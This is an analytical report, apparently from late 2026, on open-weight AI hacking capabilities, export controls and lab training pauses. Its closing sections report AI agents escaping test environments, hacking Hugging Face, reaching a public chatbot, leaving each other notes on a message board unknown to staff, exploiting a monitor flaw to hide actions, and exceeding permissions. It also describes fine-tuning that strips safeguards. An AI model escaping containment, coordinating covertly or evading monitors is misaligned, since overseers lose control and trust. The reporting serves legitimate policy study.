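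Later that month, the two governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never wrote an exploit that let it run any code it chose. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of them.

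K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. A one-in-ten success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A year earlier, every model in OpenAI's tests had failed at simulated network attacks unless it got hints.

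### GLM-5.3 and the Mythos forecast

The strongest closed hacking model of spring 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws first. In early June, Andrew Strait of UK AISI forecast that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have similar abilities, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. UK AISI was more careful in July, noting that the gap it had measured between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos had made in April.

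By one measure, an open model did so within about four months. In mid-August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu's own results put the model ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and behind only those two at writing exploits.

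Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on the Chrome flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs (12.2%) and Mythos in 56 (13.7%), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open models as dangerous, though it benefits less obviously from admitting that a free competing model nearly matched its most restricted one.

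| Open model (2026) | Test | Result | Gap | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Short tasks | Matched Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Short tasks | Matched Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | Simulated network | Matched Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI |
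| GLM-5.3, August | Chrome exploits | Close to Mythos Preview | About 4 months | Anthropic |

These comparisons don't show that any open model has matched the best closed one at everything an attacker needs. GLM-5.3 nearly tied only in writing exploits, and earlier open models were further behind on long attacks against a whole network. Running such a large model also takes expensive hardware, so not everyone who can download it can use it well.

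### Reported attacks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known AI-assisted attack of this period used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. At the time, the best open models were six to ten months behind closed ones on UK AISI's hacking tests, which may be one reason a well-funded group accepted the risk of using an American company's service.

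Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer tools sold under the same name and found that one used Mixtral, also an open model, and the other used xAI's Grok through its commercial service. If sellers can use either kind, losing open models would raise their costs or lower the quality of their tools rather than put them out of business.

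Some malware has also used open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a program called LameHug that used an open Qwen model to write its commands, and tentatively attributed it to Russian military hackers. LameHug reached Qwen through an online service, which could have cut off its access. Researchers at New York University built a ransomware prototype that ran on the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The security company ESET found it and, in August 2025, announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, without knowing its origin.

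Some attackers use other people's models. In 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's software sent it a full set of working instructions. The instructions were to search for vulnerable systems, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, 2026). The attackers looked for open models on companies' own servers as well as stolen access to commercial ones. Either way, the victim paid for the computing, and the attackers didn't risk having their own accounts banned.

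Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one self-directed program lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so it doesn't show how often the attack works. It also received more than 127,000 requests from outside, but most were scans, probes for exposed files or attempts to use stolen keys, so counting them all as AI attacks would greatly exaggerate the number of such attacks.

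### Why incident counts cannot settle the comparison

Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says that Anthropic also found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and banned and reported accounts. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had a log of their requests to check.

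The number of reported cases depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it anyone detects:

reported cases = actual cases × share detected.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers use closed models 1,000 times and open ones 2,000 times. If providers detect 30% of the first group and investigators trace 3% of the second, the public will hear of 300 cases with closed models and 60 with open ones. Closed models will seem five times as dangerous even though attackers used open ones twice as often. But there would also be 60 reported cases with open models if attackers had used them only 200 times and investigators had traced 30% of those uses, so no one could tell from the reports alone which had happened.

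Other sources of evidence depend less on providers, but each misses some cases. Investigators can find an open model's name inside malware that queries the model while it runs, as LameHug did. If an attacker instead uses a model on their own computer to write ordinary malware, the finished program may contain no sign of it. Decoys such as Symantec's only detect attackers who look for other people's models. Police can examine a suspect's computer after an arrest, but attackers who get arrested are probably less careful than the rest.

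Companies' incentives also affect which incidents they report. A laboratory that discloses misuse shows that it monitors its users, which is good publicity for closed models, but it also reveals that its safeguards failed. Security companies sell protection, so they have reason to announce the first attack of its kind. Published reports confirm few attacks with open models and many with closed ones, but this is weak evidence that attacks with open models are rare or that attackers prefer closed models.

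### What defenders gain

Defenders use open models too, sometimes because closed ones refuse to help them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to work out what had happened. Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack, CBS News reports, and the company turned to open-weight models. A hospital or bank may also prefer an open model so that it can examine a breach without sending confidential records to an outside company.

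Open models are now good enough for much of this work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But on CAISI's exploit-writing test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos scored 57%. If both results are right, GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier in writing exploits, the skill attackers need most, than in the skills defenders need, though attackers also have to find flaws.

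More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models help people find and fix flaws. Many signatories sell cloud computing, chips or services, and they benefit when open models are popular. OpenAI sells closed models, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

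The benefits of open weights should be assessed in the same way as the harms, by comparing them with what defenders could do using closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI let vetted organisations use their most capable hacking models, which gives those defenders a head start over attackers, whereas an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The gain from open weights is therefore greatest for organisations that can't get vetted access, can't afford it, or can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. Nobody has measured that gain or compared it with the extra attacks that open weights enable.

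### What a delay can achieve

If open models follow closed ones at a steady distance of L months, their ability at time t is what closed models had L months earlier:

open(t) = closed(t − L).

On these terms, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model closed postpones its spread by about L months, and the benefit depends on what people do during that time. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

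Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders fix half of the remaining serious flaws every three months. After four months 40% are left, and after seven months 20%. The narrowing of the gap from seven months to four would then double the number of flaws still open when attackers get the tools. If defenders fixed nothing, attackers would find the same flaws after four months or seven, and the longer delay would only postpone the damage.

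Zhipu briefly delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights, giving selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model first. In the same example, adding two weeks to a four-month gap would reduce the share of flaws left from 40% to 35%. That helps, but the permanent restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI may not achieve much more once an open model matches the models they restrict.

A delay probably helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers, though many customers are slow to install it. Developing a vaccine or tightening controls on laboratory supplies takes much longer, so a few months may make little difference. For biology, keeping the knowledge out of open models altogether would help more than a delay if it worked, but O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it can work only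 in part.

The length of the delay is also outside any one government's control. An American ban on releasing open weights in 2025 would have stopped gpt-oss, which, according to OpenAI's evidence, added little to what attackers could already download. The ban would not have applied to the Chinese laboratories that released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and could have affected them only to the extent that they had learned from American open models.

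## Where users and developers went when access to models was restricted

Someone who loses access to an AI model can do without it, pay for another company's model, or download an open-weight one. A restriction removes demand only if people do without, because otherwise they switch to another model, possibly one that nobody supervises their use of. The US government briefly and unintentionally tested this in June 2026, when it cut off foreigners' access to two of the strongest closed models.

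### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

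Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that lawyers saw the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Until then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

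The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass safeguards. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified it.

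On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the requirement for both Mythos and Fable. He cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

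An order aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off American customers. Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses that relied on the models had to stop mid-task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could accidentally break such an order if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. A company with many foreign staff might reasonably prefer a model it can run on its own computers.

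Most customers probably switched to other closed models for those weeks, since Anthropic's older models and its American competitors' models were still available. The episode is better evidence of how abruptly a government can withdraw a model than of where people go when they have no supervised alternative.

### The case for national and open alternatives

The first letter made no exception for allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president responded by publicly warning that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that another country might turn off overnight. They also describe a wider rush to find other suppliers, which theories of economic coercion predict. But nobody could build an alternative in 18 days, so the early reaction was mostly statements and plans.

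The order has been compared to American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its system and China built one. If the comparison holds, allies may spend a lot to protect themselves against a cut-off that never comes, and will keep using the American product in the meantime, as Europeans did with GPS.

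A national frontier model would be harder to build than the comparison implies because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A country that budgeted for a three-year project at today's cost would need eight times that budget to match the leaders at the end if costs doubled each year, and about 43 times if they rose by a factor of three and a half. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems.

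Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper forms of independence than national frontier models, such as running models on domestic hardware, pooling resources with neighbours, negotiating guaranteed access and keeping open-weight models as a hedge. They also say the danger to dependent countries is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The June order strengthened the argument for alternatives but did not make national frontier models more affordable. Open weights became more attractive by comparison because the US government cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

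### What copies of software repositories can show

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, look for a similar turn towards open models over a longer period. They study activity on GitHub, where programmers share code in folders called repositories. To modify someone else's project, a programmer usually starts by copying, or "forking", its repository into their own account.

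Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks in the five weeks before and after each of four American policy events. Three were the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making. None of them restricted access to a model, so the study tests whether developers turned to open software when chips became harder to get, not where users go when they lose a model.

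For each week they calculated

change = average forks per repository that week − average in the week before the event.

After the events, forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in the group associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the rules that directly limited access to chips, which is consistent with developers responding to those limits.

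However, the two groups do not reliably show which country a fork came from, because Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour it happened. They counted forks recorded at hour 17 or earlier as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study did too, the Chinese group includes forks made during the whole working day in India and most of Europe, and during the morning in New York.

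The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day and the American group six. If the total increase of 0.155 forks had come from all over the world and been spread evenly over the day, the Chinese group would still have risen by 0.116 and the American group by 0.039, a ratio of three to one. The actual ratio was about 12 to one, so the unequal hours could exaggerate the difference but can't explain all of it.

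Holidays may have contributed as well. If the study counts weeks from the date of each event, the comparison week for the October 2022 rule almost coincides with China's National Day holiday, and forks would have risen when people went back to work. The weeks after the December 2024 rule include Christmas, when many Americans stop working. They also include DeepSeek's release of its V3 model on 26 December, which would have drawn Chinese programmers to language models even without the rule.

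To deal with such problems, Jin and colleagues also compared language-model repositories with other repositories:

(China − US, language models) − (China − US, other software).

This correction removes changes that affected all kinds of software equally, as a holiday might, but not a surge of interest specific to language models, such as one caused by a popular release. The figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include this correction.

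Jin and colleagues describe the pattern as "consistent with" a response to policy and say that the controls are "associated" with a more open Chinese industry. They had no comparable group of Chinese developers unaffected by the rules. The Chinese government was also promoting open source before the first chip rules, in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

A fork is also a poor measure of use, since many programmers copy a repository and never run it, while others download a model without forking anything. A fork doesn't imply a preference for Chinese models either, because a copy of Meta's Llama counts the same as a copy of Alibaba's Qwen. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied American open models extensively.

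One study found that after October 2022 the number of Chinese papers on techniques that save compute or memory rose relative to the American number. Hicks's theory that people invent ways to use less of a resource when it becomes scarce would predict this. But the study compares numbers of papers rather than shares of all AI papers, so general growth in Chinese AI research could have caused at least part of the increase.

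### How far Chinese open models have spread

American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of large open-weight models, but Chinese companies including Moonshot and Alibaba now lead, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This happened without the American restrictions on open models that Zuckerberg had warned would cost the country its lead. Even the worldwide rule of January 2025, since abandoned, would have controlled only closed weights.

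Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because an automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, and a company may download it once and serve thousands of people.

The number of modified versions that other developers build is a better indicator of which models people work with, but the result depends on the models chosen. Jin and colleagues compared two pairs of similarly sized models on a public leaderboard.

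| Size | American model | Modified versions | Chinese model | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 | 55 | Qwen2.5 | 207 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 3 | 287 | Qwen2 | 33 |

Developers built nearly four times as many versions of the smaller Chinese model as of the smaller American one, but almost nine times as many versions of the larger American model as of the larger Chinese one. The leaderboard data end in March 2025, so they exclude later Chinese releases that came much closer to the frontier.

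Chinese models have spread widely among researchers. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Researchers at companies in both countries also mention each other's models, with a modest preference for domestic ones.

American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that company lawyers avoid naming Chinese models, and that the patents therefore understate their use. Timing may also matter, because American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months. Most of those that mention DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, could not have become public before July 2026. Qwen is older, so timing doesn't fully explain the pattern.

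Some use of Chinese open models is visible to American companies. Zhipu offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The American provider can close a customer's account even though the model is Chinese.

### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may make the world less safe. Gomes reasons that people who lose access still want AI, so they turn to informal tools, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western regulation. Regulators then see less of what people do, without a proportionate fall in risk.

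| Step in the argument | Evidence Gomes gives | How far it supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries cannot train leading models themselves | 30 countries have public cloud regions with AI chips; the US has about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters | Strongly |
| People still seek AI after losing access | In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used banned AI tools | Partly; it does not count people who stopped |
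| They move to less supervised systems | Chip smuggling; more than two million public models on Hugging Face | Weakly; neither followed a restriction on models |
| Harm does not fall in proportion | None that measures harm | Assumed |

The consultancy Gartner's survey of cybersecurity leaders covered public AI tools. An employee who secretly uses a commercial chatbot avoids the employer's supervision but is still subject to the chatbot company's. Hugging Face grew while releasing open weights was legal. Its growth shows that there are many alternatives, which makes displacement easier, but it doesn't show that a ban caused anyone to switch to them.

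The argument is also stronger for some restrictions than for others. Closing a monitored service such as Fable could push users towards models that nobody monitors. Gomes is mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models, but people who run those models on their own computers are already unmonitored. If a developer stopped releasing weights and sold access instead, some users would move to a service with more supervision.

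He replies that closed models are vulnerable too. In one experiment he cites, researchers compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. That is a serious weakness in any service that lets customers retrain a model. But the provider can inspect the training examples or stop offering retraining, and neither is possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

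Gomes prefers monitored cloud services with subsidised access, or open weights combined with chips that can verify what people run on them. He accepts that some people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Subsidised access would most help ordinary users in countries with few AI chips, who have little reason to avoid oversight but may be unable to pay.

### When delay and friction still reduce harm

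Even if some users move elsewhere, a restriction can reduce harm. Let d be the share of attackers whom a supervised service stops, m the share who move to an unsupervised model after losing that service, and q how often they succeed with the replacement compared with the original. Closing the service reduces harm if

m × q < 1 − d.

In an invented example, 100 attackers use a service that stops 40 of them, so 60 succeed. When the government closes the service, 70 attackers move to an open model and 30 give up. If 80% of those using the open model succeed, that makes 56, slightly fewer than before. If 90 attackers move instead, 72 succeed, more than before the restriction.

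In both cases the authorities can no longer see the attackers who move. Gomes is right that this is a drawback, because a provider that sees an attack can warn victims and report the attacker. But harm can fall even when the authorities see less, so evidence that use has moved out of sight is not enough to show that a restriction failed.

The value of m probably varies a great deal between people. Setting up a large open model takes skill and expensive hardware, which would discourage someone acting on impulse much more than a state intelligence agency. Open models lag behind closed ones, which lowers q until they catch up. UK AISI measured that lag at four to seven months for hacking. Nobody has good estimates of m, though, and in this example the result reverses somewhere between 70% and 90%.

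The formula also leaves out lawful users, who far outnumber attackers. The June order took Fable away from all of them to reduce the risk from a few attackers, including from some who were using it to defend computer systems. A restriction that slightly reduces harm may not be worthwhile if many people lose something useful. Exempting vetted users reduces that loss, which may be why the Commerce Department restored Mythos to trusted partners first.

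### China's proposal to license its own models

China may soon restrict the open models that other countries might use as a hedge. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The consultation ended on 15 November, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. However, companies immediately had to start registering exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry before making them.

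The draft would ban the export of six of the technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the banned group includes certain AI systems that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and training methods of the strongest large models.

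According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft rules cover a large model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model is thought to reach the compute threshold, and the largest used about a fifth as much compute. Four, including Kimi K3, exceed the parameter threshold. The ranking test could cover many more, because the rules do not specify whose rankings count.

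Officials probably included a parameter threshold because Chinese laboratories often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. These models need little training compute for their size, so a compute threshold alone would miss them. But ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could stay just below two trillion parameters, or hurry to release a larger model before the rule becomes final.

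The draft restricts open releases much less than its thresholds suggest. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the Commerce Ministry said that technology already public would be exempt and that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as a company applied. Installing a covered model on a customer's systems abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not.

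Beijing would therefore control transfers of the model itself, but not the kind of access that Washington restricted in June. If Beijing made licences hard to get, foreigners could still use Chinese models as a service, but they would depend on a Chinese company to keep the service running.

State media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing deals. If so, registration delayed them by less than a week. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that companies can't rely on the automatic licences until the government publishes the final rules.

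Some Chinese laboratories have become more cautious since the proposal. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. They link these decisions to the proposal, but Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025. Selling access earns more than giving a model away, so Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons.

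Beijing also has good reasons to keep models open. Chinese laboratories have gained users and trust abroad by releasing free weights, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China's position could change, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

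If China did stop approving releases, foreign users could keep running the weights they already had. Jin and colleagues found that versions modified by outside developers often match or beat the originals, but that the improvement is smallest for large models, so the best downloaded models would fall behind the frontier fastest. A model that was eight months behind American ones when releases stopped would be 20 months behind a year later, unless outside developers improved it. A government that chose Chinese open weights because Washington might switch off an American model would keep its existing copy, but would need Beijing's permission to get a newer one.

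## The record of pauses and delayed releases

Unlike export controls, which restrict others, a pause restricts the laboratory that adopts it and puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. There had been hardly any AI pauses before the summer of 2026, so both sides of the debate over pauses argued from theory and from precedents such as the halt in virus research.

### The letter that asked for six months

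The letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* led to neither the six-month pause it called for nor the government moratorium it proposed if the laboratories refused. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. That spring Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like a global surveillance regime. Their argument was against a permanent ban, which the letter had not requested.

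Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, but this does not show that the laboratories complied. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and Gemini was not ready until December.

The letter's indirect effects are harder to assess. Later in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy naming conditions under which it would stop developing a model. The letter may have encouraged these policies, but so may GPT-4 itself and the AI rules that governments were then preparing. The letter's closest successor is *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal that 1,178 employees of AI companies had signed by the summer of 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support international mechanisms for slowing frontier AI if that became necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed them. This was a smaller request than the 2023 letter's,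 since it set no date for slowing down. By then Altman had accepted that AI might have to slow. TechCrunch attributed this partly to a recent hacking incident at OpenAI, which suggests that events changed his mind more than the letter did.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic had committed in its policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Part of its stated reason was what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others did not. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

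The reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that pauses alone loses influence and makes the world no safer if less careful companies fill the gap. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and under the new condition only a clear leader has to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the condition may rarely apply. Anthropic also had ordinary commercial reasons to drop the pledge, nine months before it listed on the stock market. The company itself, though, says competition led it to weaken the promise, which it had never yet had to keep.

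OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still committed it to pause development when a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Within six months of Anthropic's change, OpenAI thought it might have a model at that level.

### Dates, scope and exceptions in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company said that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the hack, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

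The table refers to two stages of training. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and learns from feedback.

| Halt | Dates | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks after the July hack, exact dates undisclosed | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, products |
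| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | One reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its most capable models | ChatGPT and paid access for developers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Public release | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's postponement | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research, some releases |

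OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It would not tell reporters when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. In its summary, *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stresses that it did not pause all research, training or customer-facing products. Even some work on Astra continued, on computers that already met the new security standard. The halt was therefore narrower than the one Forlini describes in the Preparedness Framework.

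OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers more strictly and to extend automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring system is now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't rule out a serious breach in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test in which the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs in September. Because it had delayed the large run by only weeks, an overhang had little time to build up.

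The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent looking up information in a training environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The training run already penalised such behaviour, but OpenAI abandoned it permanently and planned a new one with more safeguards. It disclosed the pause on 25 September. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

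These pauses meet the earlier test for whether a pause buys time for safety, since each ended with new protocols or tests. Detection had also improved since before the July hack, when agents left each other notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed. But the September escape came only 23 days after the large run restarted, so the first pause had not made the containment reliable. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they again found ways onto the live internet. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said in October that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI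 training after security overhaul* (2026).

The agents' attacks on its own defences had the unadvertised benefit of exposing a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions.

OpenAI's other halt concerned a release. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within them, so a safety result for one version evidently doesn't carry over to the next.

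### What rivals released in those weeks

Other developers kept putting out models. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, according to Hindustan Times. Two days later SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6, 9to5Mac reported. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and Bloomberg reported an experimental DeepSeek model on 21 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security.

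OpenAI still had a leading model after the first pause. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. On 7 September the two models tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' index with 53 points. A company can pause training and still release a leading model within weeks, because it has already done most of the work on that model.

Anthropic took the lead during the second pause. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, and by the 29th the model led the index alone with 58 points. OpenAI's pause cannot have caused this, because it began only two days before the launch, and Anthropic must have finished training the model before then. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra more plausibly hurt OpenAI's position, since that model might have regained the lead in October. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but with restricted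 access at first.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, partly slowed down in these weeks. Qianlong reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training after finding that its own models had broken out of test environments. Neither company can therefore serve as a full-speed baseline for judging the other's slowdown.

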